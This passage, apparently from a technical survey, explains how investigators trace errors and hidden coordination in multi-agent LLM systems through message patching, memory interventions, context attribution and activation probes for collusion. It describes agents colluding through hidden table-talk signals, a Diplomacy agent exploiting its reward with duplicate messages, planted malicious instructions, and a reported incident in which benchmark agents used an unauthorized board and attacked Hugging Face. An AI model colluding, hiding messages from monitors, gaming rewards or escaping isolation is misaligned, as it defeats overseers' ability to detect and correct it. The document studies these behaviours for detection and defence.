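To test whether the planner's cache carried the wrong discount rule in the case of the $306 bill, an investigator could rerun the planner on the same order with a corrected notebook and give the new cache to the solver. The new cache would differ from the original only in the rule and whatever the planner derived from it. The planner has to be rerun because nobody can edit the rule in the cache directly.

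### Restoring parts of a message

A full swap shows whether a message's content matters. To find where in the message that content is, Zhang and Emu adapt activation patching. They start with another example's message, put back one part of the right message, and calculate the share of the score restored, as before. The run with the right message is the clean run, and the run with the other example's message is the corrupted run. The score is a difference in log-probabilities that measures how strongly the receiver favours an answer. The restored part can be a range of positions, a layer, or only the keys or values, so an investigator could restore just the positions where the planner read the notebook.

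The share is useful only when the two full messages have clearly different effects. If their scores differ by 0.1, a random change of 0.1 in the restored run moves the share by 100 percentage points. Zhang and Emu therefore calculate the share only when the difference exceeds the variation between identical runs. They also require that restoring the whole message gives a share of exactly 1. They have published the method but no results from it.

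Even a large share needs careful interpretation, because a partly restored cache mixes content from two questions and may be unlike anything the receiver normally gets. Different positions can also carry the same information. The planner uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so the discount rule may be present both at the positions where it read the notebook and at all later positions. Restoring either set could then bring back the whole effect.

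The method could show whether LatentMAS's latent thoughts carry any information. In the test with made-up facts, the solver received a cache with 544 positions. The first 180 held the planner's prompt and the next 40 held its latent thoughts. When Cheng and colleagues tried a version of LatentMAS that discards the prompts and sends only the newest latent thoughts, accuracy fell from 100% to about 3.5%. This is consistent with the solver getting the facts from the stored prompt, but only about 19% of the outputs contained a readable answer, so the change may just have stopped the solver from working properly. Cheng and colleagues suggest swapping the prompt positions and the latent thoughts separately. If only the prompt positions matter, the channel is mostly a fast way to let the solver read the planner's prompt.

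## Tracing behaviour to stored memory

Memory is a communication channel with a delay. A text or latent message usually reaches its receiver within the same run, but a notebook entry can go unread for weeks and then change an agent's answer to a task that didn't exist when the entry was written. To trace the $306 bill, an investigator has to identify the agent that wrote the wrong discount rule, the retrieval step that later selected it, and the agents that acted on it.

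### Write, retrieve, use

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this chain with two formulas:

$$a_t = \pi\big(x_t,\, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\, g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent has an input $x_t$, goals $g_t$ and a memory $M_t$. The function $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves part of the memory, and the model $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$. The function $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the memory, using the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. In a team with a shared notebook, other agents also update $M$ between this agent's steps.

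When writing to memory, $\mathcal{U}$ may add entries, summarize, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes a common design in which a language model extracts the important facts from a stretch of conversation, so each entry is a rewrite of its source. If a later summary merges the wrong discount rule with two correct ones, the wrong rule no longer has a separate entry that can be identified as the cause or removed.

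A stored memory can also lose the name of the agent that wrote it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gives a team of language-model agents a memory of past tasks. The past experiences included in an agent's prompt describe a similar task, how it went and what to learn from it, but not which agent learned it. Even if the store keeps the name, a log of prompts won't show it.

Retrieval makes entries compete with each other. A typical system, as *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, scores entry $m_i$ against a query $q$ by

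$$\text{Score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cdot \cos(v_q, v_i)$$

and gives the agent the $K$ entries with the highest scores. Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are lists of numbers that represent the query and the entry, and their cosine is higher when they point in more similar directions. The weight $w_i$ represents the entry's importance, and most systems set it to 1. A new entry can therefore push a correct rule out of the top $K$. The agent then makes a mistake because of a rule it didn't read, and its prompt contains no trace of that rule.

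Finally, an agent can read an entry and ignore it, so finding the discount rule in the planner's prompt doesn't prove that it mattered.

A system could make behaviour easier to trace to stored memory by recording who wrote each entry, when, from which messages or older entries, and which agents later retrieved it. Liu and Li describe NeuroTaint, a method that follows untrusted content through a model's reasoning and persistent memory to sensitive actions, even after the wording has changed. Showing that the content changed the outcome still requires an intervention.

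### Two ways to remove an entry

An investigator can remove a suspect entry from the memory store and rerun retrieval, or remove it only from the retrieved text. The two tests can give opposite results.

Suppose the notebook returns two entries per query, and these three score highest for the order of 60 boxes:

| Entry | Author | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Discounts apply to the whole bill, including shipping" | Planner | 0.82 |
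| B: "Show shipping on its own line" | Solver | 0.74 |
| C: "Take the discount off the final total" | Checker | 0.71 |

The planner and the checker both read A and B, and the bill comes to $306. The investigator then makes each of these changes for both agents, with the rest of the notebook as it stood during the original run:

| Change | Entries the agents read | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | $306 |
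| Remove A from the retrieved text | B | $310 |
| Remove A from the store | B and C | $306 |
| Remove A and C from the store | B and an unrelated entry | $310 |

Removing A from the retrieved text shows that A caused this bill. If A is removed from the store instead, C takes its place in the prompt and repeats the mistake, so deleting A wouldn't fix the system. Someone who ran only the store test would wrongly conclude that A was harmless. The store test could also overstate A's harm if C stated the correct rule, because some of the improvement might come from reading C.

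Rewriting an entry is often more informative than removing it. If the investigator changes "including shipping" to "excluding shipping" in the retrieved text, the prompt stays almost the same and the investigator can predict a specific answer, $310. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two tests. A model answers without the entry, with it, and with an altered copy, which shows whether the entry helps and whether the benefit survives small changes. The implemented agent also uses the benchmark's labels for harmful entries, so its results can't show how well the interventions alone would detect harm.

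Another test is to keep the memory fixed and change the task. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) does this to test whether agents follow misleading associations in memory. Entry A came from a job for a different supplier. If the planner applies the entry's rule no matter which supplier the order names, it is using the rule without checking whether it applies to that supplier.

None of these tests measures every effect of writing entry A. The checker may have read A and then written entry C, which remains after A is deleted. To measure the full effect, the investigator would have to return to the job that wrote A, prevent the write and rerun every job since. Checking provenance records is an easier way to find entries like C, but it works only if the system recorded what the checker had read.

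### Context attribution

Testing entries one at a time is slow when an agent has read fifty of them. Context attribution estimates how much each passage in a model's input contributed to a given output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem under that name. Its method looks for the passages that led a model to write something, which may differ from the passages that support it. For example, if the solver misreads a correct entry, that entry led to the wrong total even though nothing in the input supports that total.

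ContextCite doesn't generate new answers. It keeps the original answer and measures how likely the model would be to write it with some of the passages missing:

1. Divide the input into $d$ passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences, but notebook entries would also work.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones, remove the passages marked 0, and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer.
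3. Convert the probability to $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $n$ random lists $v_1, \dots, v_n$.
5. Choose a constant $b$ and a weight $w_i$ for each passage to minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. If including entry A raises the probability of "$306" from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever else is in the prompt, its weight is about $\ln 9 = 2.2$. The last term, which $\lambda$ controls, shrinks the weights and sets most of them to zero. This lets the method work with few samples when only a few passages matter. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite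 gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

The task is harder when several passages lead to the same answer. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions five times in long documents (MuSiQue) and added five false texts per question to a database from which the model retrieved 50 texts (NQ). Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the named passages that were malicious, and times are in seconds per answer with Llama 3.1 8B.

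| Method | MuSiQue precision | Time | NQ precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Show the model one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

Leave-one-out did badly because when one malicious passage was removed, the others still produced the wrong answer, just as C replaces A in the notebook. TracLLM divides the passages into groups, scores each group by methods that include Shapley values, keeps the highest-scoring groups and splits them in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each group contains one passage. The researchers timed ContextCite with 500 removals per answer to match the amount of computation TracLLM uses. With its default of 64 removals, ContextCite should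 take roughly an eighth as long, perhaps with lower precision.

Surprisingly, showing the model each passage alone (last row) was nearly as accurate as TracLLM and took about 1% of the time. I suspect it did so well because each planted passage in this test could cause the wrong answer on its own. Suppose one notebook entry lists a customer as "gold" and another gives gold customers a discount on shipping. Neither entry leads to $306 alone, so this method could miss both, while TracLLM also scores passages in groups.

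*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method by some of the same researchers, uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages because attention spreads out when several passages point to the same answer. On another question set, HotpotQA, it reached a precision of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM reached 0.80 in over 100 seconds. Attention may be less reliable with other models, though. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a simpler attention score performed almost as well as ContextCite with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

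A low score can also mean that the model didn't need the passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared the scores before and after training a model on the same information. For the four methods they tested on Llama 3 8B, including ContextCite and TracLLM, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They treat this as a failure of the methods. It seems to me partly a correct result, since a model that has learned a fact may depend less on reading it. But the result still matters for anyone who uses the scores to clean up a notebook, because an entry that one agent doesn't need may be essential to another that runs on a different model.

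Context attribution covers only the last stage of the chain. It can pick out entry A from what the planner read, but it can't identify who wrote it or detect a correct rule that retrieval left out. *TRACE* (2026) covers more of the system by having a language model read the whole run and judge whether a prompt, knowledge base, tool or skill introduced the error. As with other methods that only read a log, its diagnosis still needs to be tested.

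### Following an error for twelve turns

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked errors from the moment they entered memory. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns between an assistant and a simulated user. At the third turn, the assistant gave either a correct answer or a matching answer with one false claim. The claim could affect later turns because the assistant stored it or because the user assumed it was true in the next question.

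The researchers controlled these paths separately, which gave four versions of each conversation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the error appears at a later turn and 0 otherwise. Its first subscript says whether the memory received the erroneous ($e$) or the correct ($c$) answer, and the second says the same for the user's next question. Then

$$\text{memory effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ec}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}], \qquad \text{question effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ce}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}]$$

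With both paths open, the error appeared in Qwen2.5-7B's next response 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version. After twelve turns, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Errors that had disappeared from ordinary responses could still remain in memory, or come back when the researchers asked about the fact directly. The memory path generally had the longer-lasting effect.

The error gradually faded when the model rewrote a single summary after every turn, but remained in memory when the model stored each turn as a separate entry. A stored entry affects an answer only if retrieval selects it.

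Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing each path once, three turns after the error, and then asked direct questions about the false claim. The figures measure how much more often the error appeared than in the clean version, averaged over the later turns.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
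| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to almost exactly the combined reduction, so the paths seem to have worked nearly independently here. For the notebook team, this suggests that deleting entry A would leave some of the damage in any job where the planner has already sent out a plan based on it.

The researchers kept only conversations in which the false claim had reached the memory, 125 of the 144 for Qwen. Their results show how long an error lasts once stored, not how often a system stores one. Each conversation was also continuous and involved only one assistant, so the experiment is weak evidence about a rule that one agent writes and another retrieves in a separate job. *HiMPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to manage memory, proposes a test closer to that problem, which removes needed information from memory and checks whether the credit scores identify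 the write responsible.

### Swapping a robot's past

With a robot, researchers can replace the whole memory and hold everything else fixed. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, did this with Mem-0, a trained control program that stores past observations. In one simulated task, the robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty by then, so the current camera image doesn't show which one is right. The researchers created pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same situation and ran the program with the memory from each.

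Changing the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. The robot moved towards the correct tray 73% of the time, but it did so with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a second task, changing the memory changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose. A test that recorded only whether memory affected the action would have given both tasks a perfect score.

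Stopping the test too soon can cause the opposite mistake. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the stored history partway through a run with one that pointed to a different tray. Just after an early replacement, the robot's movements didn't favour either tray, but in all 24 continuations it later went to the tray its new memory pointed to. As a control, they rebuilt the robot's own history and put it back, and 47 of 48 runs still succeeded. The act of replacement is therefore unlikely to have redirected the robot.

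On a physical robot, the effect of memory was harder to see. Changing the random seed altered the planned joint movements about nine times as much as changing the memory did.

Mem-0 stores separate observations in a memory bank. A recurrent network instead carries a fixed-size set of numbers from one step to the next and updates the whole set at each step. It has no entries to delete, so an investigator has to swap or edit the numbers. Zhang and colleagues used recurrent programs only to check their method on simple tasks with known answers. In one task, the program always chose the option that matched its history. The swap test can therefore detect a working recurrent memory, but this result provides little evidence about the memories that agents develop through reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

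## Reading the activations of several agents together

Two agents that have secretly agreed on an outcome can each give plausible reasons for it in their messages, and someone who reads only those messages may notice nothing wrong. The agents' activations may still differ from those of agents that made no such agreement, so an investigator with access to them might detect it. But a probe normally reads one network, so the investigator also needs a way to combine several agents' activations into one judgement about the group.

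### From one agent's score to a judgement about the group

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion, in which at least two agents communicate and then act together in a way that harms others. Its benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee scenarios in which four copies of one model discuss two options and vote, for example on which of two patients should get a liver transplant. Each scenario runs once with four honest agents and once with two of the four secretly instructed to push for a particular option and able to talk privately beforehand.

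The researchers train a probe on these committees in four steps:

1. Record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, from layers in the middle of the network.
2. Label each agent as a colluder or honest. Rose and colleagues used only the 36 runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.
3. Rescale the activations and find the direction $d$ that best separates the two groups.
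4. Give any new agent $j$, with rescaled activations $z_j$, the score $s_j = z_j \cdot d$. A higher score means that the agent looks more like a colluder.

They then combine the four agents' scores or activations in five ways:

- **Peak Suspicion** is the highest of the four scores.
- **Deception Split** is the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the two lowest.
- **Asymmetry Probe** is a classifier that uses the mean of the scores, their variance, their range and the Deception Split.
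- **Sorted Concatenation** puts the agents in order of score, joins their activations into one long list and trains a classifier on it.
- **Activation Alignment** ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity of every pair of agents' activations.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If an unfamiliar task raises every agent's score by 1, Peak Suspicion rises to 3.1 and could cause a false alarm, while Deception Split stays at 1.8. But if all four agents collude and have similarly high scores, Deception Split is close to zero.

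Deception Split also identifies two suspects, the agents with the highest scores. Rose and colleagues prove that these are the most likely pair if exactly two agents collude, the scores are independent, and every score has the same normally distributed noise. Independence is doubtful, since all four agents read the same discussion. The benchmark tests only whether a method detects collusion in a run, which is possible even when an honest agent has one of the two highest scores. Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment assess only the group as a whole, so identifying the colluding agents would require a further step.

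### Results on new tasks

Rose and colleagues tested the methods on two kinds of task that were not in the training data. One consists of six families of team projects, such as reviewing code or writing a news story, in which two agents try to slip in a flaw or a bias. The other is a blackjack game in which one player uses hidden messages in ordinary table talk to tell another when to bet more.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the average over the team projects, then the blackjack result.

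| Method | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
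| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

On committees from domains held out of training, at least one method reached 1.00 with every model. The best method also scored at least 0.99 on blackjack with every model, though the best method varied. Deception Split did worse than chance with GPT-OSS, and Activation Alignment was perfect on blackjack with Qwen but useless on Qwen's team projects. A developer would have to choose a method before knowing what kind of collusion to expect.

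The averages also hide large differences between project families. With Qwen, Peak Suspicion scored 1.00 on code review but 0.32 on a software deployment task, where honest teams usually looked more suspicious than colluding ones. Each family has at most six runs with collusion and six without, so these figures are rough. GPT-OSS produced no usable collusion in three of the six families.

A high AUROC may not be enough for a practical alarm. With Llama, the best method caught 38% of the collusive team projects when Rose and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest runs. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, 100,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark and puts the share caught at 17 to 23%, using the best method for each model whose activations are public. It also points out that each set has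 at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and the benchmark cannot measure a 1% rate.

Larger teams make detection harder. In teams of eight Qwen agents with two colluders, the best AUROC on the projects was 0.64, although every method still scored nearly 1 on blackjack. Telling four-agent teams that they were under evaluation had a smaller effect, lowering Deception Split's average across the new tasks from 0.89 to 0.82.

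### A transcript reader on the same card games

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to read the table talk from 20 games with collusion and 20 without, and decide whether anything suspicious was happening.

| Reader | Help given | Collusion caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 | 0 |
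| Qwen3 32B | Committee examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 | 0 |

Claude's score was perfect when it was given blackjack examples, so the transcripts contained enough information to detect the collusion. The probes' advantage is that they needed no examples of this kind of collusion. When Claude was given only the committee examples, the closest match to the probes' training data, it detected the collusion in 11 of the 20 games.

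The comparison still favours the probes in two ways. The readers had to give a yes-or-no verdict, while AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. More importantly, the readers saw only the public conversation, while the probes used activations that each agent computed after reading its private instructions. A colluder's instructions state explicitly that it is secretly working with someone, so the probe may be detecting that the agent has read such an instruction. If so, an overseer with access to the prompts could read them instead.

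Rose and colleagues tried to rule out simple cues by varying the wording of the instructions and giving all four agents the same final request. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither group had secret instructions, so this doesn't show what the main probe responds to. A more informative control would give two agents a harmless secret, such as planning a surprise party for a colleague, and check whether the probe flags them.

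Activation Alignment has a similar problem. The players in an honest blackjack game have the same job, but in a collusive game two of them have special instructions, and those instructions alone could make their activations less alike. In four of the six families of team projects, the agents have different jobs or topics whether or not they collude. This may partly explain why the method did worse there, but it can't be the whole explanation, because with Qwen the method scored only 0.32 on the stock-picking projects, where all four analysts have the same job.

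### Collusion that nobody asked for

A test without secret instructions avoids this difficulty. Rose and colleagues used an existing setup in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a bug limits the length of their messages so that neither can check the other's work properly. Sometimes they accept it anyway. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. According to Claude Sonnet 5, only two of these rounds contained any stated reasoning about colluding.

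The probes were trained on the Qwen committees, and the agents here also ran on Qwen3. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe were all between 0.49 and 0.51, which is about chance. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are the methods that point to particular agents, so although the activations contained some sign that something had happened in the group, the individual scores didn't help to identify who was responsible.

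The labels are also less certain than those in the committees. The researchers define collusion as requiring at least two agents, but here a round counted as collusion with only one. They acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded deliberately. A probe for secret coordination should not respond to a merely careless agent, so some of the apparent failures could be correct results.

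### Removing a direction while the game continues

Even a perfect probe can't show whether an agent uses the information it detects, so an investigator also has to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Lorè and colleagues did this in their third experiment on messages between game-playing agents, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For every second layer, they separately averaged the activations after messages that stressed mutual benefit and after messages that stressed self-interest. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $d$. They balanced the examples by the partner's last move so that $d$ would not simply represent whether the partner had just played A or B.

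They first added $d$ to the activations on prompts that they had not used to compute it. From about layer 18 of 28, this consistently shifted the choice between A and B, and by more than adding a random direction of the same size. Then they removed the component along $d$ each time an agent chose its move:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation before the edit and $h'$ is the activation after it. The agents wrote their messages without any edit, and the game continued from the resulting moves.

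Removing the component at layer 18 or earlier did not reliably increase how often agents switched between A and B. Removing it at layers 20, 22 and 24 increased switching in both models. The largest effect in Qwen was at layer 22, where switching rose from 6% to 70%. The agents remained about as certain of each move as if they had given one option a 97% probability, so they were switching between confident choices of A and B rather than choosing at random.

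This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the agents' behaviour over a whole game depends on this part of their activations. But Lorè and colleagues did not try removing a random direction, so removing another direction at those layers might also have caused switching. The two kinds of message also favoured different moves, so $d$ may represent "play A" or "play B" more than cooperation or self-interest. It would be useful to try the same edit with the collusion probes. If removing the probe's direction from two colluders left their votes unchanged, the direction would be a sign of collusion that the agents don't rely on when they vote.

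### Finding behaviours that nobody specified

A probe can find only what its labels describe. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for unexpected behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and to reconstruct the activations from them. Training keeps almost all the features at zero for any given input, so the few that are active often correspond to concepts a person can recognize.

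Yan and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They gave the transcripts to a different model, Gemma, and applied an autoencoder with about 262,000 features to Gemma's activations. They looked for features that became more or less common over Qwen's training, then used a language model to group similar features and describe them.

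This method doesn't require access to the agents' own activations, so an outside party with the transcripts could use it, though the transcripts included the agent's written reasoning and tool calls as well as its messages to other players. But Gemma can't detect anything that doesn't appear in the text, and detecting such things was the main reason for reading the colluding agents' activations.

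One group of features showed the agent adopting the persona of Napoleon. A more useful discovery was that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each during part of the game, and had also begun to write duplicate diary entries. The diary entries earned nothing, so a developer who searched only for ways to exploit the reward could have missed them.

The features also helped to explain a failed training run. Its rewards matched those of a successful run until about the ninth batch of games, but its features began to differ at the sixth. The failing agent had not learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. A developer who had only the failing run might not have recognized the warning in its features.

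Many of the descriptions were less useful to people than they seemed. When Yan and colleagues gave language models two short passages and asked which came from later in training, 26 of 29 descriptions of feature groups improved the answers. Results varied widely in a study with 32 volunteers. A description of players dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. The study collected only 277 responses for 18 descriptions, about 15 each, so the figures for each description are uncertain.

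The researchers also added ten of the behaviours to the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe this increase as clearly significant, but their test statistic matches 20 games per condition, not the 10 they report in the text. With 10 games, the result would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold. Because they added all ten behaviours at once, the result also doesn't show which of them helped.

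### Different models, limited access and circuits

Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model in their main tests, which is necessary because the same position in two models' activations can mean unrelated things. In one exploratory test, they applied a probe trained on Qwen3 32B to GPT-OSS-120B, cutting the activations to the same length because Qwen's contain 5,120 numbers and GPT-OSS's 2,880. The best AUROC was 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs showed the behaviour in question, so this is very weak evidence that a probe can transfer between models.

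In a team with different models, an investigator could train one probe per model, put the scores on a common scale and then use Peak Suspicion or Deception Split. Activation Alignment compares the activations directly, so it would need some way to translate between the models.

Many investigators can't read activations. Companies that run open-weight models and developers testing their own systems can, but customers who use a closed model through its provider usually have to rely on the provider to run the probes. If a system combines models from two providers, each provider may be able to read only its own agents' activations, and neither could calculate a group score without the other's data.

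A more detailed explanation would trace circuits, the connected components inside a network that carry out a particular computation. Researchers have used circuit analysis to work out how single networks do tasks such as addition. Poupart and colleagues suggest using it on agents that learn from rewards, for instance to isolate the part of a shared network that chooses actions. They also suggest grouping agents into teams by the similarity of their activations, and comparing activations across agents to find learned messages with similar meanings. Their position paper includes no experiments, so these ideas still need to be tested.

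A circuit-level account of the $306 bill would have to identify the components that carried the discount rule from the notebook into the planner's plan, and those that the solver used to turn the plan into a total. The work on collusion and on the Prisoner's Dilemma finds directions in activations but doesn't identify the components that write or read them. When agents communicate only through text, an investigator could analyse the planner and the solver separately. They would edit the planner's components, record how the plan changes, and then give the changed plan to the solver.

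## Auditing the record of who told whom what

Most of the methods so far start from a message whose sender and reader are known. An investigator who replaces the planner's plan, for example, already knows that the planner wrote it and the solver read it. In a team of three agents, the design makes this clear. When hundreds of agents share a channel, especially one that nobody designed, the investigator first has to work out from records who told whom what.

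### What the log has to contain

A communication audit has to establish who wrote each message, who read it, what the readers did next, and how complete the record is. For the $306 bill, the audit might find that the planner wrote the discount rule during an earlier job, and that the planner and the checker later read and applied it. But if the log is missing an earlier message in which the checker suggested the rule, the planner will wrongly appear to be its source.

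An audit doesn't require restarting the system, so it can do without some of what a faithful replay needs. But it needs more detail about identity and delivery:

| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| An identity that the system assigns to each agent | Agents can choose, change or share the names they use |
| The full content of each message and its channel | The same content can arrive by several routes |
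| The action that produced the message | A script can keep sending messages long after an agent starts it |
| Whether the message arrived | Failed attempts otherwise look like messages |
| Every read, with the reader and what it received | A message on a shared board may have no readers or hundreds |
| What the writer had already read | This separates the source of a claim from agents that repeated it |
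| The time of every action | A message can't have caused something that happened before it |
| The reader's later actions | Without them, nobody can tell whether the reader responded |
| Restarts, cut-off logs and other known gaps | These help in estimating how much is missing |

The system also has to store the log where the agents can't edit it. The investigators of a large incident in July 2026 lacked several of these fields and had to reconstruct them.

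### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them began using an unauthorized shared message board, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the agents had worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

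They had two main records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After joining the fragments, they counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that the entries they couldn't classify contained a few thousand more. The second was a set of transcripts, eventually about 1,300, each recording one agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Many were millions of tokens long.

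The agents chose the names on their messages, and at first the investigators weren't sure that each name always referred to the same agent. They also misread one frequent term as a phase of a project until their last visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a major coordinator. The agents themselves had trouble with impersonation. By the end of the period, agents had published keys for signing messages under 19 names, but the investigators found only about 430 signed messages.

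### Matching writers with readers

To connect the two records, Wijk and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts one section at a time. In each section, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarized them using the surrounding text. The investigators then matched the writes with the reads to build a database of messages with known writers and readers, and some context for what each message meant.

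The database contains about 110,000 messages, probably more than the agents sent. Some are duplicates, created when the matching fails to link a write and a read of the same message. A larger share are probably failed attempts to post, which a log with delivery records would have excluded.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action happened. They found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking a clock, and spaced the actions between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with three actions in between, they would date those actions 10:05, 10:10 and 10:15. When they hid known times and estimated them this way, the median error over about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

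The test was easier than the real problem because known times tend to occur close together. The largest error in the test was about nine hours. The order of events is therefore reliable in most places, but anyone asking whether an agent changed course before or after reading a message should check how far away the nearest known time is.

### Testing how much is missing

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If a transcript was missing, the search would find no such action for its agent's messages. The database of matched messages couldn't have revealed missing transcripts, because it contained only what was already in the transcripts.

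They ran the test on an early set of about 285 transcripts and again on the final set. OpenAI also repeated the early test, first on the same messages and then on a larger sample.

| Transcripts | Who searched | Messages | Writer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | The investigators | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| About 285 | OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| About 285 | OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
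| About 1,300 | The investigators | 100 on any subject | 93, plus about 6 matched to an agent but not to an action |

The first set clearly contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack, but a sample of 15 is too small to estimate the share precisely. Finding 3 of 15 is consistent with a true share of about 4% to 48%.

The first two rows also show how much depends on the search. If the transcripts contain the writers of a share $c$ of the messages, and a search finds a writer that is there with probability $s$, then

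$$\text{expected share found} = c \times s$$

The first search found three of the 15 writers, but at least six were in the record, so $s$ was at most half for these messages. A search that misses writers makes the record look less complete than it is. False matches make it look more complete, but they are easier to rule out when the search points to a specific action, as it did for 93 of the 100 messages in the final test.

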